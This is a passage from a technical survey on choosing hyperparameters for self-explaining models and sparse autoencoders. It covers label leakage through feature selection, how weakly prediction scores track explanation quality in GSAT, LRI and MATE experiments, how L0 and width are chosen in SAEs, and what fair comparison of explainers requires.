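The selector hides 62.5% of the values, but each of its outputs occurs for only one input, so the predictor can recover both features and the label perfectly.

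A selector that examines the whole input before choosing can easily break this rule. Sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), proposed by Oosterhuis and colleagues, starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses only the visible values to decide whether to stop and, if not, which feature to uncover next. It never hides a feature it has uncovered. A doctor works the same way when ordering one test at a time and choosing each based on earlier results.

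A drawback of this guarantee is that the first choice is blind, meaning that its probabilities are the same for every input. This is unavoidable when all combinations of feature values can occur and the explanation may contain only one feature. In other cases, the rule allows some choices that depend on the input. For example, if every picture contains exactly one ball, a selector may always show the ball, because the visible pixels already explain why it chose them.

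To test existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues used a problem with ten binary features and calculated almost exactly how well a selector without leakage could possibly predict for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit. TabNet, a network for tabular data with built-in feature selection, predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten. This is the clearest evidence that these methods encode the label in their choice of features, because it doesn't rely on a second trained model to detect this.

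Oosterhuis and colleagues got a more encouraging result for validation scores when they reran the problem with the eleventh feature, using 10,000 examples each for training and testing. SUWR had the highest test AUC at 0.810, followed by INVASE (0.792), TabNet (0.789), L2X (0.781) and REAL-X (0.748), so choosing the method with the best held-out predictions would have picked the only one that cannot leak. They suspect that leakage gives a model more ways to overfit, but they did not test this directly. The rest of the ranking is less encouraging, since REAL-X came last although it always selected the eleventh feature, while INVASE came second and selected it only 56% of the time.

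Irrelevant features also hurt performance unusually badly on this problem. A network that received all eleven features had an AUC of only 0.558, compared with 0.818 for one that received just the relevant ones. On the digits, where the full image is easy to classify, L2X's code worked very well on new images.

For SUWR itself, held-out prediction does measure how much the visible values say about the label, which it does not for L2X or INVASE.

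### Codes that raise the validation score

In the most recent tests, Azzolin and colleagues generated graphs of red and blue nodes in which the label depends on which colour is more common, and added one green and one violet node to every graph. SMGNN, trained in the usual way, classified 98.9% of the graphs correctly, and DIR, limited to 1% of each graph, classified 98.0% correctly. Both models' explanations highlighted the green and violet nodes.

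Azzolin and colleagues also deliberately trained models to encode the answer in their choice of features. They assigned each class some irrelevant parts of the graph, such as background pixels or punctuation, and added a training term that pushed the selector to highlight the parts assigned to the true class. Across three models and four datasets, test accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of normal training in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, both on handwritten digits, it rose from 89.9% to 95.3% for SMGNN and from 41.8% to 94.7% for DIR. A user choosing by validation accuracy would probably have preferred the models with meaningless explanations. The gains may not come from encoding alone, because the extra term also teaches the selector the labels directly, and they recommend switching off the usual penalties for this kind of training.

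The experiments covered GSAT but not LRI, although the theorem applies to both. The noise in LRI makes encoding harder than the theorem suggests. In the proof, the predictor receives the keep-probabilities, whereas in LRI's training it receives only the points that survive a random draw. Suppose each of two classes has its own marker point, and the selector always keeps the correct class's marker and keeps the other with probability α = 0.5. Half the time both markers survive and the predictor has to guess, so it is right only 75% of the time.

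With five marker points for each class, the accuracy rises to 98.4%, because all five wrong markers survive in only one draw out of 32. In the collision data, points from the left and right halves of the detector could serve as the two sets. The penalty for keeping five points with certainty is less than a quarter of the penalty for keeping all 23 or so muon hits. The noise therefore increases the penalty for using a code, but it can still be lower than the penalty for the true explanation.

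## How far prediction scores and explanation quality move together in experiments

Encoding shows that a high prediction score can accompany a meaningless explanation, but not how often this happens. A user who chooses settings by prediction score needs to know the correlation ρ between that score and explanation quality across the configurations of one method.

### What a given correlation is worth

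Let Z be a configuration's prediction score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across configurations. If explanation quality has mean μ and standard deviation s, and rises or falls with Z along a straight line on average, then

quality = μ + s · (ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) · W),

where W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent of Z. The user tries n configurations and keeps the one with the highest Z. Its expected Z is m_n, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, while the expected W is still 0 because W played no part in the choice. Compared with picking a configuration at random,

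expected gain in quality = ρ · s · m_n.

The value of m_n is 1.03 for 4 configurations, 1.63 for 12 and 2.51 for 100, so a longer search adds little. The LRI-Bernoulli grid has 12 configurations, from three values of β, two of α and two training schedules. Suppose explanation AUC has a standard deviation of 10 points across such a grid. A user with explanation labels can rank configurations by explanation quality itself (ρ = 1) and gains 16.3 points. A user with only prediction scores gains 4.9 points if ρ = 0.3 and nothing if ρ = 0. If ρ is negative, tuning does worse than picking a configuration at random.

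These figures are averages, and with ρ = 0.3 the chosen configuration still has worse explanations than the average configuration about three times in ten. The gain is measured against that average configuration, so a default setting that is already 5 points better than average would do as well as the search.

The formula assumes that configurations are independent and normally distributed, which is only roughly true of a small grid. It also assumes that the explanation labels measure quality without error. Its riskiest assumption is that explanation quality is linearly related to prediction score. If the few configurations with the highest scores encode the label, ρ can be positive overall even though the top-scoring configuration has a useless explanation.

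Noise in the validation score also lowers ρ. If the configurations' true classification AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the finite validation set adds independent errors with the same standard deviation, ρ is multiplied by √(0.25/0.50), or about 0.71.

### Two versions of LRI

The LRI paper gives both scores for LRI-Bernoulli, which deletes points, and LRI-Gaussian, which moves them. The table shows test results for two network types on all four datasets.

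| Task | Network | Classification AUC, Bernoulli | Classification AUC, Gaussian | Explanation AUC, Bernoulli | Explanation AUC, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay into two muons | EGNN | 98.52 | 98.85 | 78.57 | 94.34 |
| Decay into two muons | Point Transformer | 97.39 | 98.04 | 87.06 | 93.11 |
| Decay into three muons | EGNN | 86.56 | 86.67 | 78.71 | 80.02 |
| Decay into three muons | Point Transformer | 86.44 | 86.03 | 77.72 | 79.58 |
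| Molecules | EGNN | 99.81 | 99.88 | 90.64 | 97.28 |
| Molecules | Point Transformer | 97.93 | 98.80 | 91.69 | 95.35 |
| Protein binding | EGNN | 86.93 | 87.53 | 57.07 | 50.32 |
| Protein binding | Point Transformer | 86.83 | 86.71 | 59.53 | 54.05 |

The version that predicted better also explained better in six of the eight rows, which is more agreement than one might expect from the arguments against the rule. However, LRI-Gaussian had the better explanations in all six rows on muons and molecules, so these rows are mostly repeated evidence about one method. On the protein data, the differences in prediction are effectively ties because they are much smaller than the variation between seeds.

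The size of a lead in prediction is also a poor guide to the size of the lead in explanation. With EGNN on the two-muon data, a 0.33-point lead in prediction came with a 15.8-point lead in explanation AUC, but with Point Transformer on the molecules, a 0.87-point lead in prediction came with a lead of only 3.7 points.

These are two methods rather than two settings of one method, so comparing them bears only indirectly on ρ. Miao and colleagues report results only for the configurations they selected, but a separate experiment adds one more point from LRI-Gaussian's grid on the two-muon data. With β fixed at 0.01 and the noise scale and training schedule also fixed, explanation AUC was 94.7, 91.9 and 94.4 on the three network types. The configurations chosen by validation AUC scored 95.5, 93.1 and 94.3, an average of 0.6 points higher. Either LRI-Gaussian's explanations barely depend on these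 settings or validation AUC is a weak guide to them, and one extra configuration is not enough to tell which.

### GSAT and its rivals

The GSAT paper contains evidence both for and against the idea that prediction scores and explanation quality move together. All of it comes from Spurious-Motif, a dataset of artificial graphs in which the base is spuriously correlated with the class in training but not in testing. The first table compares four self-explaining models built on the GIN network. IB-subgraph selects part of the graph without adding noise, and GSAT* is GSAT started from a network already trained to predict.

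| Model | Accuracy (%), b = 0.5 | Explanation AUC, b = 0.5 | Accuracy (%), b = 0.9 | Explanation AUC, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-subgraph | 54.36 | 57.29 | 46.19 | 47.29 |
| GSAT | 52.74 | 78.45 | 44.22 | 71.97 |
| GSAT* | 46.62 | 85.55 | 39.74 | 83.59 |
| DIR | 45.49 | 78.15 | 37.61 | 49.08 |

The most accurate model had the worst explanations at both levels of b, and the correlation between accuracy and explanation quality across the four models was −0.73 at b = 0.5 and −0.15 at b = 0.9. Because IB-subgraph was so slow, Miao and colleagues tried only three values of its main weight and used five random seeds instead of ten. Its explanation AUC varied by 14 points between seeds at b = 0.5. Limited tuning may therefore explain some of its poor results.

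Across variants of GSAT, the correlation between accuracy and explanation AUC has the opposite sign. Besides removing the penalty (β = 0), Miao and colleagues tried removing the noise, and removing both. The next table gives the correlation across the four variants. It also shows how far above the four-variant average the explanation AUC was for the most accurate variant and for the variant with the highest explanation AUC.

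| Network | b | Correlation | Gain from choosing by accuracy | Gain from choosing by explanation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.5 | 0.98 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| GIN | 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| GIN | 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| PNA | 0.5 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| PNA | 0.7 | 0.86 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| PNA | 0.9 | 0.69 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Choosing the variant with the highest prediction accuracy gained, on average, 5.2 of the 7.5 points available in explanation quality, and with GIN at b = 0.5, accuracy and explanation quality rank the variants identically. These results are the best evidence in the GSAT paper for tuning on prediction. But a correlation from four data points is very uncertain, and even a high one doesn't guarantee that choosing by accuracy will work well. With GIN at b = 0.7, the correlation was 0.86, but the variant without a penalty was the most accurate by half a point, and choosing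 it lost most of the possible gain.

As before, the random pairing of motif and base in the test graphs favours choosing by accuracy. Three of the four variants also lack a part of the method as designed, so the scores vary much more than they would under ordinary tuning.

A wide spread makes a correlation look stronger than it will be among close competitors. Suppose ρ is 0.8 over a broad range of models, and the user is choosing among configurations whose prediction scores vary only a fifth as much. If the straight line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation within the narrow group is

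0.2 × 0.8 / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.2² × 0.8²) = 0.26.

This may explain why Zhu and colleagues found that explanations improved with accuracy across 150 models whose accuracy varied widely, even though configurations that predict almost equally well give very different explanations.

Whether accuracy and explanation quality move in the same direction can depend on the network, as results for one ordinary setting show. The setting is whether to start from a trained network, as GSAT* does. With GIN, starting from a trained network lowered accuracy by 6.1, 7.9 and 4.5 points at the three levels of b but raised explanation AUC by 7.1, 11.5 and 11.6, so a user tuning on accuracy would have wrongly rejected it each time. With PNA, it raised accuracy by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.5 points and explanation AUC by 7.2, 2.9 and 0.9, so the same user would have rightly accepted it.

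### Training time and the choice of model

The number of training epochs is also a setting. Choosing it by the lowest training loss would have failed for PGExplainer and GraphMask on Mutag, where the explanations got worse as the loss fell. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is why the original papers on these explainers recommend training for only a few epochs. But without explanation labels, there is no obvious way to tell whether a few epochs are enough on new data.

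The same experiments show that explanation quality can depend heavily on which of several similarly accurate models is explained. The models that PGExplainer explained on Mutag were all about 90% accurate and differed in their random seed, yet its explanation AUC had a standard deviation of 17.1 points around a mean of 60.9. By the gain formula, using explanation labels to pick the best of ten such runs would add 1.54 × 17.1 = 26 points and give about 87. PGExplainer's developers had reported 87.3. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier work's use of a selected pre-trained model. Selection could produce a gap of this size, but the match doesn't prove that anyone picked the best of ten, and other details of the two experiments may differ.

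### Nine settings with the same accuracy

*A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini, 2021) comes closer to reporting both scores over a full range of settings. Its method, MATE, changes how a graph network is trained so that post-hoc explainers will work better on it. Each training step runs GNNExplainer briefly on a random node, adjusts the network to make that explanation task easier, and then updates the network for its main task. The settings are K, the number of explainer steps, and T, the number of adjustment steps, and both control the model's training rather than the explainer applied afterwards.

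The test used a tree with six-node rings attached, where the network must distinguish ring nodes from tree nodes and the edges of the ring are the true explanation. As K went from 10 to 90 in steps of 10, validation accuracy stayed at 98%, while PGExplainer's explanation AUC ranged from 82.1 to 91.8, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Choosing K using explanation labels would have raised the AUC 5.0 points above the average, close to the 5.4 that the formula predicts for nine configurations. Choosing K by validation accuracy would have gained nothing, at least with accuracy rounded to the nearest percentage point.

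Part of that spread is noise, since the configuration with K = 30 and T = 3 has an explanation AUC of 90.0 in one of the paper's tables and 87.0 in another. There is only thin evidence that K works best between 20 and 50, as Spinelli and colleagues suggest, because K = 80 scored 90.1 and K = 20 only 85.0.

Varying T did change validation accuracy:

| T | Validation accuracy | PGExplainer, explanation AUC | GNNExplainer, explanation AUC |
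|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 89.3 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 98% | 87.0 | 52.3 |
| 5 | 98% | 83.2 | 55.4 |
| 10 | 92% | 85.0 | 54.5 |

The correlation between validation accuracy and explanation quality is 0.02 for PGExplainer and −0.12 for GNNExplainer. Ranking the four values of T by explanation quality gives opposite orders for the two explainers, so no score computed from the model's predictions alone could identify the best T for both.

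Validation accuracy is no better as a guide to whether to use MATE at all. Across six datasets, ordinary training had the higher validation accuracy in four and tied in two, but PGExplainer's explanations were better with MATE in all six. The explanations differed most on BA-2Motifs, the graphs with a house or a ring. Ordinary training had a validation accuracy of 100% and an explanation AUC of 10.1, against 99% and 96.3 with MATE. An AUC of 10.1 means PGExplainer ranked the edges in nearly reverse order. In the GSAT paper, it averaged 84.6 on the same dataset over ten ordinary models, so the low score probably came from an unlucky model or setup. It is still a useful warning, because validation accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

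A small grid of configurations cannot give a precise estimate of the correlation ρ. If a study found a correlation of 0.3 across 18 independent configurations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.7. The study would need to include several datasets and networks before a user could rely on the result.

### Words that people marked as important

Human annotators can mark the words in a text that justify its label. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) measured how well such markings in six datasets fitted four kinds of model, from logistic regression to the language model RoBERTa. One measure, sufficiency, is 1 minus the drop in the predicted class's probability when the model receives only the marked words. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.75, sufficiency is 0.80.

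RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but the words annotators marked were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests in five of the six datasets. Much of this apparent negative relation between accuracy and agreement with people could come from differences in the models' confidence. A low-confidence model that gives its predicted class a probability of 0.60 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one will have a sufficiency of about 0.90 even if the annotators marked nothing. A second measure, the drop in predicted probability when the marked words are removed, showed the opposite relation and was higher for the stronger models.

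Following a single model through training avoids comparing different kinds of model. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one epoch, but both explanation scores kept fluctuating and did not always peak in the epoch with the highest accuracy. Carton and colleagues describe most of these changes as modest, but they would still matter to anyone who picks an epoch by accuracy and then compares similar explanation scores.

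Another of their experiments gives more support for tuning on prediction. It measured accuracy when the model saw only the words annotators had marked. In four of the six datasets, this was higher than accuracy on the full text, either immediately or after retraining RoBERTa on the shortened texts. The difference was clearest for film reviews, fact checking and reading comprehension. On these datasets, a selector that found the annotators' words would have a higher prediction score than one that kept the full text. For short film-review snippets and personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, the full text gave better predictions, so tuning on accuracy would favour selecting more words than people had marked.

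The fourth success is harder to interpret. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and retraining on the marked words helped a lot. But annotators marked close to 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other and 16% when the answer was "neither", so a retrained model could learn something about the answer from the amount of text it received. Human explanations can encode the label too, which would raise the prediction score without making the marked words any more informative.

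### Better predictions, less readable explanations

Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, built a model whose explanation is part of its computation. Each node i gets a learned importance qᵢ, and the layer replaces the node features x with the values z that minimise

Σᵢ qᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ)² + zᵀp(L)z.

The first term keeps a node close to its own feature when qᵢ is large. The second lets the structure of the graph determine z where qᵢ is small. In this term, L describes the graph's connections and p is a learned polynomial. The values of qᵢ and the shape of p are the explanation.

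One task was to predict a graph's diameter, the number of steps in the shortest route between the two nodes farthest apart. With one set of hyperparameters, the average error was 1.20, and the model gave high importance to nodes on the edge of the graph and low importance to those inside. That makes sense, because the diameter runs between outlying nodes. With a deeper network for computing the importances and a different way of pooling the nodes, the error fell to 1.12. A user tuning on prediction would choose this second set, even though Tremblay and colleagues cite its explanation as an example of one that can be hard for people to understand.

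This comparison covers only one pair of configurations, and a more readable explanation is not necessarily more correct. The second explanation may accurately describe a better but less intuitive calculation. In that case, choosing by prediction score gave the right model for a user who cares about what the model relies on, but the wrong one for a user who wants to learn about graphs.

On a simpler task, counting the green nodes in a graph, all five runs with the reported settings were 100% accurate, so accuracy gave no basis for choosing between them. The run with the lowest validation loss gave green nodes higher importance than almost all other nodes. Other solutions gave very high importance to every node. This is enough to solve the task because the model then ignores the connections and just counts colours. Both explanations correctly show that the connections don't matter, but only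 the first shows which nodes matter.

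## Choosing sparse autoencoders by how well the model still predicts

Researchers who study language models often want a list of the features a model uses in general, not scores for the parts of one input. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and they usually judge its settings by how well the SAE preserves the model's internal activations or predictions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

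A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents each token as a vector of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model used in most of the experiments below, the vector has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. According to a popular hypothesis, the vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a much larger set. For example, the vector for the token "Paris" might combine directions for "city", "France" and "proper noun".

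An SAE tries to recover these directions by computing

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec,

where x is the activation vector and x̂ is its reconstruction. The vector a has one entry for each learned feature, or latent. The function σ sets most entries to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², often together with a penalty on a.

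The two main settings are the number of latents, also called the dictionary size or width, and L0, the average number of latents active per token. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the user chooses the width, and that it is separate from the number of true features, which nobody knows. In a TopK SAE the user sets L0 directly, because σ keeps only the k largest entries. BatchTopK keeps k per token on average. Other types control L0 through a penalty weight. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that if the penalty is on the absolute size of the entries, the SAE shrinks them as the lasso does.

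### Reconstruction error and loss recovered

The simplest selection score is the squared reconstruction error on held-out text. The other usual score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x inside it:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these losses are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the loss recovered is (10 − 2.8)/(10 − 2.5), or 96%.

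Scoring a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well the model still predicts is the language-model version of scoring a post-hoc explainer by a frozen model's accuracy on masked inputs. The labels are the next tokens, which are already in any text. Reconstruction error is closer to LIME's R², since it compares the SAE's output with the model's own activations.

Both scores tend to improve as the SAE gets bigger and less sparse. These are results for TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026):

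| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 3.11 | 93.0% |
| 4,096 | 40 | 2.50 | 95.4% |
| 16,384 | 20 | 2.63 | 95.2% |
| 16,384 | 40 | 2.08 | 96.8% |

The percentages overstate how well the model still predicts, because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much. At 95.4%, the loss was still 0.339 per token higher than normal, so the model gave the correct next token a probability about 29% lower on average (geometric mean).

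A user who minimises only the error will therefore tend to choose large, dense SAEs. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) used validation reconstruction error to choose among five penalty weights for an SAE on image data. More often, researchers fix L0 first and prefer the SAE with the lowest error at that L0. The chosen L0 is largely a convention. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), for example, usually chose the penalty weight that brought the number of active latents closest to 50.

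### A wrong L0 can improve the score

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this practice on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Their smallest model had five features at right angles to each other, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. When they lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, so was this component. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

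A larger model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Yet at that L0, the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features (4.88), so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one.

An example with two features shows why. Feature 1 appears alone 40% of the time, both features appear together 40% of the time, and neither appears the remaining 20% of the time. Each has a strength of 1, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. If its latents match the true features, it reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when that feature is alone but misses feature 2 whenever both appear, so the average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the first latent instead mixes features 1 and 2 in the proportions 0.6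 to 0.4, the error is 0.31 when feature 1 is alone and 0.08 when both appear, which averages 0.154. The mixed latent would still give a lower average error if feature 2 sometimes appeared alone, because the second latent could reconstruct it perfectly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved a general version for an SAE without bias terms. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, tilting a correct latent slightly towards an omitted feature reduces the error. A slightly looser penalty improves prediction in the lasso for the same reason.

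The theorem doesn't fully match their experiments. It predicts positive mixing between any two features that sometimes appear together when the SAE has to leave one out, but in the five-feature model uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. This is probably because the trained SAEs had a bias term, which can supply the average amount of whatever the SAE leaves out, so that only the correlations remain to be exploited.

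### Setting L0 without labels

If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore proposed choosing L0 by the average overlap between latents,

c_dec = average of |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| over all pairs of latents,

where wᵢ is the direction of latent i. Two latents that match different true features at right angles have a cosine of 0. If a third feature makes up a component of 0.3 in each, their cosine rises to 0.09. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With only 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent, so the right L0 depends on the width.

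To test the score on real models, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They had no true features to compare against, so they used more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a few latents can classify labelled text. c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked at around the same L0. Most publicly available SAEs with a reported L0 had an L0 below 100.

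The rule is less exact than in the toy model. On one Gemma layer, c_dec was almost flat over a wide range and its minimum lay well inside the flat part, so the user has to judge by eye where the sharp rise begins. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, and recommend using it alongside probing when labels exist. The score also assumes that true features are nearly at right angles, but some overlap is correct if a model represents "dog" and "wolf" by similar directions.

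The method requires training an SAE at each candidate L0. An automatic version, which adjusts L0 during training, worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones. With either method, it is safer to approach the right L0 from above. In the 50-feature model, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully learned them.

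### Proxy scores and practical tests

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. The researchers trained the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Besides loss recovered, the measures included sparse probing, removing knowledge from a model, and changing one fact about a city without changing others (RAVEL).

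The Matryoshka SAE showed the clearest conflict between loss recovered and other measures. Its training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger group, and so on, which encourages general concepts to get their own latents. It had a lower loss recovered than TopK and BatchTopK, but came first on five of the eight measures at L0 values of 40 to 200.

The choice of width was no easier. The table shows how four of the measures changed with each setting.

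| Measure | More latents | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | better |
| Automated interpretability: can a language model predict when a latent is active? | better | often worse |
| Absorption: does a latent for a general concept have unexplained gaps? | worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka | better |
| Spurious correlation removal: does deleting a few latents remove an unwanted cue? | worse for most types, better for Matryoshka | often best in the middle |

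No L0 was best for everything, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. Results for the ReLU SAE, the original design, support the "necessary" part, because it had the worst loss recovered and other types beat it on five of the eight measures.

Some of the practical tests are themselves unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested them on 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. Spurious correlation removal scored an SAE with perfect latents below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation, a related test, had a correlation of −0.03 with true feature quality at its standard setting. Matryoshka had led on both tests in SAEBench, but that lead is weak evidence that its features are better. Sparse probing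 was much more reliable, with correlations of up to 0.87.

### Benchmarks with known features

Artificial data can show whether Matryoshka's lower reconstruction score was misleading. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, with correlations and with hierarchies such as "golden retriever" under "dog". It trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, using five random seeds for each. Matryoshka again reconstructed poorly but learned the best features. Its best F1 score, which measures how well the latents match when the true features are active, was about 0.88. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, had the best reconstruction but learned poor features. When the true features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but the features it learned got worse.

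In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave four types of SAE the correct width and L0, so wrong settings couldn't explain the results. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some much more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. So SAEs with the correct width and L0 can still miss most of the true features, and SAEs with similar reconstruction scores can differ about fivefold in how many they find.

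Researchers cannot count the true features in a real model, but they can check whether SAEs trained with different seeds agree. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) did this on an image model at an L0 of 32. TopK, BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit all explained 96% of the variance, but the average similarity between matched latents from different seeds was 0.88, 0.81 and 0.69 respectively. When two sets of latents conflict, at least one must be incomplete or wrong, though agreement does not prove that latents are correct. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that SAEs can disagree because several sparse combinations can represent the same activations equally well.

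### From artificial data to real models

The broad rankings in SynthSAEBench carried over to language models. Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit show the same conflict between reconstruction and feature quality there, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, perform about equally well in both settings. Looking for the point where c_dec starts to rise also roughly worked in both the toy model and Gemma, although the best L0 was 11 in the toy model and around 200 on Gemma.

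Finer tuning on artificial data has not yet carried over to language models. Chanin's 2026 blog post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, describes how an AI agent improved an SAE on SynthSAEBench. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching classifiers trained on the true labels. One change added a correction step to the encoder with a weight of 0.3. On language models, this setting seemed to break the SAE, and with smaller weights Chanin could not distinguish any benefit from noise. Properly testing one change can cost over $1,000 in computing. Chanin suspected that the agent had partly fitted the quirks of a single artificial dataset, and planned to build several with different properties.

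Chanin is also an author of *Sparse but Wrong*, SynthSAEBench, SAEBench and the audit of SAEBench's tests, so these four works are not independent of each other. The results of Korznikov and colleagues are more independent, and they support the same conclusion about reconstruction.

### The case for reconstruction scores

Reconstruction scores take little compute, need no labels and have very little noise. In Chanin's audit, none of the other measures separated SAEs as clearly as squared error did. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and four of those seven were reconstruction scores. On several of the other scores, the best variant was different for each seed. Low noise doesn't show that a score measures the right thing, but a user who replaces squared error with one noisy practical test may be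 choosing by luck.

Other label-free scores are not obviously better for choosing an SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared how interpretable SAEs were with how useful they were for steering a model's output. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also the more useful one only about 65% of the time.

Reconstruction also ties the latents to the model. Without it, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, an encoder could produce sparse labels that do not preserve the original activations. Korznikov and colleagues found some support for this when they trained SAEs with partly random components on real activations. These SAEs scored close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The largest gap was in explained variance (0.79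 against 0.85). The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because one version only kept each latent's direction within a cosine of 0.8 of a random one, and such a latent can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature.

Reconstruction error is most defensible as a condition that settings must meet. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) considered only penalty weights whose reconstruction error was no worse than without the penalty, then chose among them by how consistently each latent responded to a single concept. This does not reward reducing the error further, but it still depends on a suitable L0. In the 50-feature model at an L0 of 5, the same condition would have rejected the true features, because their error was almost 80% higher than the mixed features' error.

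## Fair comparison of tuned and untuned explainers

Tuning can also decide which explainer wins a comparison. Suppose two methods each have an average explanation AUC of 80 across their configurations, with a standard deviation of 5. A researcher uses explanation labels to pick the best of 12 configurations of one method, and runs the other with a single arbitrary configuration. The expected score is about 88 for the tuned method and 80 for the other, although the methods are equally good.

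Researchers usually promise a fair comparison, but they can mean several things by it:

| Kind of fairness | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Equal information | tune every method with the same kinds of labels |
| Equal budget | give every method the same number of tries, or the same computing time |
| Same selection rule | use one score to choose the settings of every method |
| Equal care | put the same effort into making every method work well |

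A comparison rarely achieves all four, and even an equal budget is hard to define. Miao and colleagues report that training for 100 epochs on one set of molecules took about 150 hours for IB-subgraph and about 15 minutes for GSAT. Trying 12 configurations with ten seeds each would take about 30 hours for GSAT and about two years for IB-subgraph. Equal computing time would instead allow about 600 GSAT configurations for every IB-subgraph configuration.

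A careful researcher runs a rival method with the settings its developers recommend, but the developers may have used explanation labels to choose those settings. PGExplainer's developers created BA-2Motifs, a dataset with such labels, and the GSAT paper later used it to compare GSAT with PGExplainer, run with its recommended settings. A new method that gets no labels could be at a disadvantage in such a comparison.

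A single selection rule doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because it may help one method and do nothing for another.

### LRI: one rule, unequal budgets

In the LRI paper, Miao and colleagues used validation classification AUC to tune every method they considered tunable. The methods' search grids differed in size. The last two columns below show the results of the gain formula, assuming explanation AUC has a standard deviation of 10 points across each method's configurations.

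| Method | Values tried | Configurations | Expected gain if ρ = 0.3 | Expected gain if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRI-Bernoulli | 3 of β, 2 of α, 2 training schedules | 12 | 4.9 | 16.3 |
| LRI-Gaussian | 3 of β, 2 noise scales, 2 training schedules | 12 | 4.9 | 16.3 |
| BernMask | 3 size penalties, 3 entropy penalties, 2 learning rates | 18 | 5.5 | 18.2 |
| BernMask-P | 3 size penalties, 3 entropy penalties | 9 | 4.5 | 14.9 |
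| PointMask | 3 values of each of two settings | 9 | 4.5 | 14.9 |
| GradGeo, GradGAM | none | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

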